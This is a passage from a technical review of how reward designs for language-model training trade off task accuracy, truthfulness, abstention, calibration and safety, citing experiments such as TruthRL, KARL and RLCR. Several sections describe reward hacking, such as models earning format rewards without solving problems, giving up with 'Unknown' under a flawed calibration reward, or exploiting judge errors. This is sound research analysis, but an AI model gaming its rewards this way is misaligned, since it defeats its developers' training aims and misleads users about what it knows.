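Only the last method ended above the starting accuracy, and a two-point lead on one competition is weak evidence of improvement. GDPO's advantage over GRPO did not hold on every test. With the ordinary length reward, GRPO was slightly more accurate on several of the easier tests, including MATH, where it scored 94.1% against 93.9%.

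Developers could use the same method for truthfulness, for instance by rewarding a clear style only when an answer passes a factual check. The check would then matter even more, because a false answer that passed it would receive both rewards.

Liu and colleagues also tested three rewards at once on programming problems. Under GDPO, adding a reward for code that runs without errors cut the share of faulty programs on the CodeContests test set from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the share of test cases passed barely changed (65.8% to 65.6%). On Taco, another test set, the share of faulty programs fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the pass rate also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%.

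### How one multiplier changes every weight

With a Lagrange multiplier, the weights move during training, and normalising the total makes their effect hard to predict. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, work out what happens when developers combine the task reward and the penalties first and normalise afterwards. The resulting advantage is a sum of separately normalised terms, in which term *j* has an effective weight of

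$$\tilde\lambda_j=\frac{\lambda_j\,\sigma_j}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here λⱼ is the weight that the developer or the algorithm sets for term j, σⱼ is the standard deviation of term j within the group, and σ_total is the standard deviation of the combined score. Every λⱼ affects σ_total, so changing one changes the effective weight of every term.

Suppose the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.4, a penalty for falsehood has 0.3, and both have a weight of 1. A penalty for harm also has a standard deviation of 0.4, but its multiplier starts at 0. If the three are uncorrelated, σ_total is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, and the effective weights are 0.8 for the task and 0.6 for falsehood. If the harm multiplier then rises to 3, the standard deviation of the harm term becomes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and σ_total rises to √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3. The effective weights fall to 0.31 for the task and 0.23 for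 falsehood, although both weights are still set to 1.

In this group, the task reward and the falsehood penalty keep the same weight relative to each other because both are divided by σ_total. The distortion appears between different questions in the batch. On a harmless question, where the harm penalty is the same for every answer, σ_total stays at 0.5 and the falsehood penalty keeps its effective weight of 0.6. After the harm multiplier rises, training therefore penalises a falsehood less than half as strongly on a risky question as on a harmless one.

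Constrained GRPO normalises each term before applying the multipliers, as GDPO does with fixed weights, so the effective weight of a term is its multiplier. Girgis and colleagues also scale the multipliers to sum to 1. Raising one therefore still takes weight from the others, but the amount no longer depends on how the scores vary within a group. As they acknowledge, the method does not optimise the original Lagrangian exactly, so the theorems about when a limit and a fixed weight coincide do not directly apply.

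The researchers compared the two orders of calculation in three settings. The simplest was a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal, with limits of 1% on stepping into lava and on running its battery low. When they normalised the total, violations fell almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. Learning was also less stable. In a related test with fixed weights, a lava penalty with a weight of only 0.01 reduced visits to lava almost to their minimum. If no attempt in a group reaches the goal, only the lava penalty varies, and normalisation scales it up to full size.

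The opposite problem appeared in a driving benchmark, where a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model planned a car's route. The researchers set limits on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction, with a target of 99% compliance for each. When they normalised the total, the multiplier for the drivable area rose nearly to its maximum, but compliance stayed below the target while the score for progress along the route kept rising. On real test scenes, compliance was 78.9% before training, 88.7% with this method and 92.8% with separate normalisation, which made the multiplier more effective but still missed the target. On the harder synthetic scenes, a Lagrangian version of PPO, an older method, scored higher overall than Constrained GRPO (0.536 against 0.516).

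In the third setting, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Girgis and colleagues made short answers the main objective and treated correctness and two formatting requirements as constraints. At 7 billion parameters, Constrained GRPO answered 88.7% of problems correctly, compared with 76.8% for GDPO and 73.1% when the total reward was normalised. GDPO's answers were about half as long as Constrained GRPO's (127 tokens on average, against 257). Both methods normalise each reward separately, so much of the difference between them probably comes from Constrained GRPO's moving multipliers, which give correctness more weight when shortening the answers starts to make them less accurate.

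None of these tests measured truthfulness or harmful text. A program can check whether a planned route leaves the road or whether an answer is an integer, so the experiments avoid the problem of a policy learning to exploit errors in a cost model.

### When training lowers a reward it includes

Correct scaling does not help if the answers that score highest overall tend to be the worse ones on a particular aim. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, express this as a covariance law. For a small update of size η, the change in the average of reward *m* is approximately

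$$\Delta R_m\approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl(r_m(x,y),\,s(x,y)\bigr)\right],$$

where *s* is the combined score. The covariance is positive when answers with an above-average combined score also tend to have an above-average score on reward *m*. If it is negative, training on the combined score lowers that reward, even though the reward has a positive weight.

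Suppose a model can give one of two answers to a question. A truthful answer scores 0.3 on the task and 1 on truth, because it admits that the evidence is incomplete. A confident false answer scores 1 on the task and 0 on truth. If truth has a share *w* of the total weight, the truthful answer scores 0.3(1 − *w*) + *w* and the false one scores 1 − *w*. The truthful answer scores higher only if *w* is above 0.7/1.7, or about 41%.

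At a weight of 30%, the truthful answer scores 0.51 and the false one 0.70, so the truth reward slows the shift toward the false answer but doesn't reverse it. If η is 1, each round multiplies the odds of the false answer by e^0.19, or about 1.21. A model that starts by giving each answer half the time gives the false one 87% of the time after ten rounds.

Normalising each reward separately would raise the threshold in this example, so truth would need more than half the weight. With only two kinds of answer, the normalised task and truth rewards are exact opposites, because normalisation removes the difference in size between the gap in truth (1.0) and the gap in task reward (0.7).

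The outcome also depends on which answers the model can produce. If it occasionally wrote an answer that scored 1 on both truthfulness and usefulness, that answer would have the highest total at any weight. Truthfulness could still fall at first, because such answers are rare and the false answers would become more common relative to the cautious ones. Truthfulness would recover only as the answers that were both truthful and useful became common.

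To see how often rewards interfere, Lu and Jiang compared nine existing methods. Five combine the rewards into one score: fixed equal weights, a Lagrangian method, dynamic reward weighting, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation (which emphasises whichever aim is furthest behind) and PAMA. The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) combine the gradients, which are the directions each reward alone would move the model's weights. On MATH-500, the rewards were accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Clarity required a final answer and signs of step-by-step structure, such as a numbered list or words like "first" and "then", so a model could easily earn this reward without solving the problem.

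Lu and Jiang counted a run as showing interference when one reward fell substantially from its peak while another improved. They tested the nine methods and one of their own on three models, and interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs. Accuracy was the reward that fell each time. Eighteen of these runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only fixed equal weights led to interference. The difference persisted in larger models. When both were trained with the same method, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B. A method that balances several rewards on one model may therefore fail on another.

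A control run shows that the extra rewards caused most of the fall. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone, it finished at 0.535, compared with 0.359 when they gave all three rewards equal weight. The conciseness reward probably made the fall worse because it compares each answer with the average length of all earlier training answers, so the standard gets stricter as the model writes less. With all three rewards, the average answer shrank from 989 tokens to 113.

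The covariance law does not fully explain these losses. Accuracy had a negative covariance with the combined score on fewer than 1% of the training prompts, so the law predicts improvement at nearly every step, yet accuracy on the test problems fell from its peak. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the fact that the law describes only one small update. The law also treats the probabilities of answers to each prompt as freely adjustable, whereas a real update changes weights that the network uses for every prompt. An aim can therefore get worse even when its covariance with the combined score is positive.

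The paper's own method, COVER, monitors each reward's covariance with the training signal and raises that reward's weight whenever the covariance falls below a target, but never lowers a weight. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. This result required the highest target tested, which the covariance never reached, so the method raised the accuracy weight at every step until it made up 74% of the total. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Targets within the covariance's normal range brought no improvement.

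Much of the gain may therefore come from giving accuracy more weight rather than from reacting to the covariance. Lu and Jiang tested this on an instruction-following task by comparing COVER with a run whose weights were fixed at COVER's averages. COVER satisfied 71.4% of the instructions and the fixed-weight run satisfied 67.6%, which suggests a small benefit from the timing of the weight changes. On a summarisation task, COVER could not prevent summaries from collapsing to about four tokens, because the reward fell faster than its weight rose.

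The study includes a safety dataset but does not test whether COVER protects safety. Harmlessness was already 0.999 before training, because the classifier looked for toxic language instead of compliance with dangerous requests. The scores barely varied, so their covariance with anything was close to zero. COVER therefore raised the weight of harmlessness at every step, to about 71% of the total. The score stayed at 0.999, since a reward that hardly varies can have no influence even with most of the weight. Normalising each reward separately would have the opposite fault, because it would magnify tiny differences in the classifier's output to the same scale as the other rewards.

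### Mixing policies instead of rewards

One way to avoid combining rewards before each update is to train a separate policy for each reward. In Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, this becomes a method called PRISM, which also trains one negative policy to produce answers that fail on any of the aims. All the policies use the same language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. When the model writes an answer, PRISM combines the raw scores *z* that the policies assign to each possible next word:

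$$z=\sum_k\alpha_k z_k^{+}-\gamma z^{-},\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1.$$

Suppose a helpfulness policy and a safety policy each have a weight α of 0.6, and the negative policy has a weight γ of 0.2. One word has raw scores of 2 for helpfulness, −1 for safety and 3 from the negative policy, so its combined score is 0. Another has scores of 1, 1 and −1, for a combined score of 1.4. The second word is then about four times as likely as the first, although the helpfulness policy alone would make the first more likely.

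This arrangement reduces the conflict between rewards but does not remove it, because every positive policy still updates the shared weights and only the negative policy does not. Memory use and computation also grow with the number of policies, although running them in parallel keeps the delay per word close to that of a single model.

Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GDPO and two versions of GRPO, one that added the rewards and one that multiplied them. On science questions, PRISM's overall score for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model was 62.7, against 45.0 for the next best method. Most of that lead came from formatting. On GPQA, the harder of the two tests, PRISM followed the format 81% of the time, compared with 28% for the best alternative, but its accuracy was only 33.0%, against 30.8%. The reported lead of 8.0 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct appears to be wrong, because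 PRISM's GPQA average does not match the formula used for the other averages. Recalculating it with that formula reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the lead was 0.6 points.

The comparison with GDPO may also be unfair. Liang and colleagues' formula for GDPO normalises the sum a second time within each group, whereas the original normalises it across the batch. In the example with two answers, the second normalisation within the group would turn −2 and +2 back into −1 and +1, removing the distinction that GDPO was meant to preserve.

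Another experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for usefulness and harmlessness, goals closer to those of a safety constraint. PRISM scored slightly higher than the other methods on both measures in all three test sets. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it scored 3.17 for usefulness against 3.03 for the best alternative, and 3.65 for harmlessness against 3.49. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the difference in harmlessness was only 0.02 (6.36 against 6.34). The results table leaves out the starting model, so it does not show how much any of the methods changed the model's behaviour.

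The policies' weights are applied when the model generates text, so developers can change the balance between policies without retraining. On a tool-calling test, raising a policy's weight improved the corresponding measure each time. Anyone who controls these weights could also turn down the safety policy.

### Quality, factuality and safety in pretraining

Few of these experiments rewarded truthfulness. One exception is *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026), which introduced rewards into pretraining, when a model normally just learns to predict text. Its method, Self-Improving Pretraining, has the model write several 128-token continuations of the beginning of a document. A stronger model judges these continuations and, in some versions, also the original text or a rewritten one. The highest- and lowest-scoring continuations then form a pair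 for direct preference optimisation.

In the main experiments, Tan and colleagues continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They trained for quality alone, quality with factuality, and quality with safety, but not for all three together. The quality judge compared continuations in pairs, and a continuation's quality score was the share of comparisons it won. The factuality judge gave 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one, using the original human text as the main reference. The safety judge classed each continuation as safe or unsafe.

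| Rewards | Judge during training | Wins on quality against the starting model (%) | Score on the added aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | GPT-OSS-120B | 86.3 | – |
| Quality and factuality | GPT-OSS-120B | 84.0 | Factuality 42.3 → 57.6 |
| Quality and safety | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned as a judge | 73.6 | Safety 76.9 → 91.1 |

Ordinary pretraining for the same number of steps left factuality at 44.0 and safety at 75.5 to 77.0, depending on the text, so further training alone does not explain the gains. Average scores on standard reasoning and knowledge tests also rose slightly in all three runs, so the added aims did not obviously reduce general ability. However, quality improved less in the safety run, which used a different judge and less carefully filtered text.

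The factuality result needs some caution because GPT-OSS-120B supplied the rewards and also graded most of the factuality tests, so the policy could have learned to write what this judge accepts. The multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, have fixed answers and need no judge. On the version with a single correct answer, the model's score rose from 22.4% to 27.7%. Some of the improvement is therefore real, but this gain of about five points is much smaller than the average gain. In the safety run, the training judge and the test judge were different models, although both used the same instructions.

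The quality reward also kept the model from appearing safe by producing nonsense. When Tan and colleagues trained the model without a judge to imitate a single continuation of its own, it collapsed into meaningless sequences of words and symbols, which were harmless but almost never won a quality comparison. In experiments that started from random weights, ordinary pretraining on rewritten text raised the safety score from 85.2 to 96.7 without any reward, and the full method reached 97.5. Most of the gain in safety thus came from the rewritten text, while the judge mainly improved quality.

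Adding the scores does not ensure that the most factual continuation gets the highest total. A continuation with no hallucination that wins 30% of its quality comparisons scores 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, while one with a possible hallucination that wins 90% scores 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Direct preference optimisation avoids GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but it still weighs factuality against quality as the sum does.

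Tan and colleagues intend the judge to be a model from an earlier round of the same cycle, but the judges in these experiments were larger models that had already gone through full training. The results therefore show what a small model can gain from stronger supervision, not from judging itself. They also found that training for safety did not improve factuality, or vice versa. A developer who wants both has to reward both, but they did not test that combination in their main runs.

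## Experiments that reward truthfulness

A reward for truthfulness has to score an honest "I don't know" higher than a bad guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if answers are scored only as right or wrong, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the question.

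Developers also use such scores to choose between models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

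### The abstention threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c*. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than abstaining earns only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so every guess is worth making. A developer can also raise the threshold by rewarding abstention. If abstaining earns *a*, the threshold with a penalty of *c* becomes (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*).

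When wrong answers lose points and abstaining scores zero, a model has to judge how likely it is to be right before deciding whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the penalty grew, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

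In one simple check, the model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score under the stated penalty of 1 from 0.46 to 0.55, but cut its accuracy on the ordinary version of the test from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the check.

### Abstention after training on the task alone

Training with a reward for correct answers can nearly eliminate abstention. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as problems missing an essential number, and instructed them to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. The trained models abstained on 2% or less of the questions in nine of the twelve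 combinations of model and test, and on at most 16% in the other three. All four had abstained more often before training.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. OpenAI's o3-mini produced these by deleting or altering information in the original problems. Three of the four models now abstained on 70% to 99% of the unanswerable test questions, including factual ones, although all the training problems were mathematical. The fourth and smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still abstained on at most 4% of the unanswerable mathematics problems. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell by five points or less on four of the five tests and by up to ten points on the fifth, which has only 40 problems.

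This reward teaches a model to recognise defective questions. It does not discourage guessing on a hard question that has an answer, because a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. It may also have taught some needless abstention, because the researchers judged only 87% of the alterations in a sample of 300 altered problems to be correct.

### A separate penalty for wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) discouraged guessing by applying the same reward to every question: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and used another language model to judge the answers. In the main setting, the models received retrieved documents, which could be irrelevant or wrong.

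The comparison included supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers. It also included R-Tuning, which fine-tunes the model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all 256 trial attempts. RLKF, an earlier method, trains on preferences between right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The closest comparison was GRPO with a binary reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG with retrieval.

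| Method | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8 | 7.7 | 43.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7 | 0.0 | 49.3 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 18.5 | 33.1 |
| RLKF | 49.5 | 19.9 | 30.6 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3 | 0.2 | 39.5 |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |

The three-way reward cut the rate of wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised the rate of right answers. Compared with the binary reward, it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and the rate of wrong answers by 20.1 points. It is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does at least 0.18 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

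Wei and colleagues rank the methods by a "truthfulness score", the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This score equals the average of the three-way reward, so it favours the method trained on that reward. The error rates are better evidence, and they depended little on which model judged the answers. TruthRL's error rate ranged from 18.2% to 20.2% across three judge models from different families.

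The three-way reward reduced accuracy more when the models had no documents to consult. In that setting, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered an average of 18.6% of questions correctly across four test sets with the three-way reward, compared with 28.6% with the binary reward and 22.7% before training. A user who wants a best guess would be worse off with the more truthful model, even though its error rate was 12.9%, compared with 70.6% with the binary reward.

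Changing the reward for abstention produced the same tradeoff in Llama. Raising it from −0.5 to +0.5 reduced wrong answers from 26.9% to 15.8% and right answers from 57.7% to 50.5%. The researchers conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but that depends partly on their evaluation also scoring abstentions as 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher than the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2.

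In a comparison directly relevant to self-training loops, the researchers replaced GRPO with repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation, using new preference data from the current model in each round. The error rate on CRAG fell from 40.9% after the first round to 29.5% after the third, then rose to 33.9% after the fourth.

### When a group of answers reinforces abstention

Under GRPO, whether training reinforces an abstention depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, with two correct answers, one abstention and five wrong answers. The rewards add up to −3, with a mean of −0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.857.

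| Answer | Advantage with the three-way reward | Advantage with the binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two right | +1.60 | +1.73 |
| One abstention | +0.44 | −0.58 |
| Each of five wrong | −0.73 | −0.58 |

The three-way reward makes the abstention more likely, even though the model answered correctly twice. Because an abstention earns 0, its advantage is positive whenever the group's mean reward is negative, which happens when wrong answers outnumber right ones. If the group had five right answers and two wrong ones, the abstention would get an advantage of −0.44. By Wei and colleagues' formula, a group penalises abstention only if right answers outnumber wrong ones, although they describe any group that contains a right answer as penalising it. The formula matches the 50% threshold that a penalty of 1 implies.

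Training still raises the probability of the two correct answers more than that of the abstention. If the model can learn the answer, it may go from guessing it to knowing it. The risk is that the model learns to abstain faster than it learns correct answers.

### When abstention spreads too early

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, used the three-way reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Abstention rose quickly early in training while accuracy fell. They report that models often ended up abstaining on every question. All the answers in a group then earn the same reward, so the model stops learning and keeps abstaining.

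The researchers traced the problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, the most common kind of group that influenced abstention. In such a group, an abstention gets a positive advantage if it earns any more than a wrong answer. The size of the difference doesn't matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With one abstention and seven wrong answers, the abstention's advantage is +2.65 whether it earns 1 more than a wrong answer or 0.01 more. Lowering the reward for abstention therefore does not make these groups encourage it less, as long as it still earns more than a wrong answer.

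The first of KARL's two remedies sets the reward for abstention according to the group of answers the model gives to a question. A wrong answer always earns −1. An abstention also earns −1 if at least one answer in the group is right, because the question then counts as solvable, but it earns +1 if none is right. KARL thus keeps updating its estimate of what the model knows from the model's own attempts, whereas R-Tuning fixes that estimate before training begins. *TruthRL* also tested combining a fixed list of unknown questions with the three-way reward, which made the results worse.

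KARL's rule discourages guessing less than a penalty of 1 does. If the other seven members of a group of eight all attempt the question, each with a chance *p* of being right, then before normalisation abstaining earns more than answering only when (1 − *p*)⁷ is greater than *p*. The threshold is therefore about 20% instead of 50%. But it depends on how often the model attempts the question. If the model already abstains 90% of the time on a question it would get right half the time, there is a 70% chance that none of the other seven members answers correctly. Abstaining then earns 0.40 on average and answering earns 0, so the first remedy alone could lead the model into the same trap.

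The second remedy reduces this risk by training in two stages. The first stage gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else on part of the data, so groups of only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect on training. It applies the new reward to the rest so that the model does not stop abstaining. Once the model has become better at answering, the second stage applies the new reward to all the data and turns persistent errors into abstentions. Results for the Llama model on two of the test sets were as follows.

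| Reward | Natural Questions: right / abstained / wrong (%) | BioASQ: right / abstained / wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 |
| Binary | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 66.0 / 0.0 / 34.0 |
| Fixed three-way | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 |

BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions that the models did not train on. In these runs, the fixed reward led to heavy abstention, though the models still answered some questions. Training with KARL produced more errors than training with the fixed reward on both sets, but it also scored higher by the fixed reward's own standard, right answers minus wrong answers. KARL scored 26.0 points on Natural Questions and 48.2 on BioASQ, compared with 23.4 and 35.0 for the fixed reward. Training with the fixed reward had therefore failed to maximise that reward.

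Gao and colleagues describe KARL as reducing hallucination while maintaining accuracy. That is true compared with the model before training, but training with the binary reward made the model more accurate than KARL did. On Natural Questions, KARL's accuracy was 13.6 points lower than with the binary reward and its error rate was 27 points lower, a much worse trade-off than TruthRL's on CRAG.

### Tuning the reward for abstention

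A simpler approach is to try several rewards for abstention and keep the best. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this with two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to the four options and kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1. The second column of the table gives the threshold each reward implies.

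| Reward for abstaining | Threshold (%) | Granite-3.3-2B: right / abstained / wrong (%) | Qwen-3-4B: right / abstained / wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 49.1 / 0.0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0.0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 50 | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| +0.3 | 65 | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

When abstaining earned a reward of 0, Granite abstained on 78% of questions and Qwen on 16%. Their starting accuracy may explain the difference. Granite got 46.8% right before training, so if it could not distinguish the questions it would get right from the others, it would lose points by answering and break even by always abstaining. Qwen got 67.5% right and would gain points by answering. When abstaining earned −0.5, neither model abstained, which is expected with four options because even a random guess has a 25% chance of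 being right.

A reward tuned for one model may therefore fail for another, and in a self-training loop the model keeps changing. The tuning was also imprecise because the test set had only about 100 questions, so a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

On open-ended mathematics, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before reinforcement learning, and never after reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25. At the initial rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight answers contains an abstention, so GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce. To address this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, this model abstained 39% of the time and got 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 66% right and 34% wrong without the fine-tuning. Errors fell by eight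 points but right answers fell by 31, probably because random labels don't teach a model which questions to abstain on.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust for difficulty automatically. For each group, they calculate the share of attempts that are right, leaving out abstentions. If this share is *p̂*, an attempt earns 2*p̂* − 1 on average under the three-way reward, so they argue that an abstention should earn the opposite, 1 − 2*p̂*. Giving abstentions this reward directly has a side effect, because it changes the group's mean and standard deviation. In the group with two right answers, one abstention and five wrong answers, it would cut the advantage of each right answer from 1.60 to 1.48. TIAR therefore calculates the usual advantages first and changes only those of the abstentions:

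$$A_{\text{abstain}}\leftarrow A_{\text{abstain}}+\lambda\,(1-2\hat p).$$

With λ = 1, the abstention's advantage rises from 0.44 to 0.87, while the other advantages stay the same. The adjustment is positive when wrong answers outnumber right ones and negative when they are fewer. The abstention's original advantage has the same sign, so TIAR increases its size without reversing it, and the threshold stays at 50%. In groups with no right answer, TIAR adds another 1 to each abstention's advantage, which could make KARL's trap worse. The experiments ran for only 20 training steps, too few to show a slow collapse.

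The measured gains were small. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether models abstain at the right times, TIAR beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would do at least that well more than a third of the time by chance. TIAR's average accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% for the three-way reward, and each result comes from a single run. According to the abstract, TIAR has the best scores in five of six categories, but according to the results section, it has the best scores in one category for Llama-3.1-8B and two for Qwen3-8B. A smaller adjustment, λ = 0.3, made abstention and accuracy collapse, so the method may also be hard to tune.

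### Rewards for stated confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and silence, a model can answer and state how confident it is. The user can then decide what level of confidence is enough. A common way to grade such statements is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

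$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2.$$

If *q* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is the true chance that its answer is correct, the slope of the expected reward with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Under the Brier score, a model maximizes its expected reward for a given answer by stating its true confidence, but the model also chooses the answer. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states 60% confidence, its expected reward is 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × (−0.36) = −0.24. If the model gives an answer that it knows is wrong and states zero confidence, it earns 0. The Brier score alone therefore rewards deliberately wrong answers more than uncertain attempts to be right.

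Adding 1 for a correct answer removes this incentive. The honest answer now scores 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, while the deliberately wrong one still scores 0. If an answer has a chance *p* of being correct and the model reports that chance as its confidence, the average score is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so the model always gains by giving its most likely answer. Damani and co-authors proposed this combination in 2025, called it RLCR, and proved that it encourages both accuracy and calibration.

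The combined reward is closely related to the abstention threshold. Imagine a set of quizzes, each with a different threshold *t*, that give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. A model that states confidence *q* in effect answers on every quiz with a threshold below *q* and abstains on the others. If each quiz has a weight of 2(1 − *t*), the total rewards for a right and a wrong answer are

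$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2,\qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt=-q^2.$$

Damani and co-authors use these rewards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that any continuous, non-negative weights with a finite total give a reward that does not favour deliberately wrong answers. A developer can therefore put more weight on the thresholds that matter for a particular use.

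The weight on calibration must not be too large. If the Brier score counts double, an honest answer with probability *p* of being right earns an average of *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative when *p* is below 50%. The model then scores higher by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. A related rule, the logarithmic score, gives ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the model's stated confidence. When developers add this score to a correctness reward of 1, the model also scores higher by giving up if *p* is below about 65%.

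*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports experiments with these rewards on three small models. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions that require combining facts from several sources, after the researchers removed two sources at random from each question.

| Reward | Easy, right (%) | Medium, right (%) | Hard, right (%) |
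|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the double Brier score, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This pattern is expected if the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to answer correctly, and some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Other causes would not so obviously lower accuracy most on hard questions. The logarithmic score, which has a higher threshold, lowered accuracy more at every level of difficulty.

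The incentive does not reliably predict how much hacking will occur. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the double Brier score drove accuracy below 0.1% at every difficulty level. On another mathematics set, BigMath, it had almost no effect, even on hard problems that the model got right only about a third of the time. The researchers do not explain the difference. A developer could therefore test a flawed reward on one dataset and find nothing wrong, even though it would fail on another.

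A reward with sound incentives can still train a model poorly. One reward that counts as safe under the theory, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, cut accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. Combining correctness with the Brier score gave 51%. It also left the model well calibrated on BigMath, where the model trained on correctness alone was overconfident. The experiments used variants of GRPO that do not divide by the standard deviation, so they do not show whether the combination works as well with standard GRPO.

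A calibrated model that always answers still makes false statements when it doesn't know, but it assigns them low confidence. This confidence score helps only if the user sees it and acts on it, or if the developer withholds answers that score below some threshold.

### Long answers

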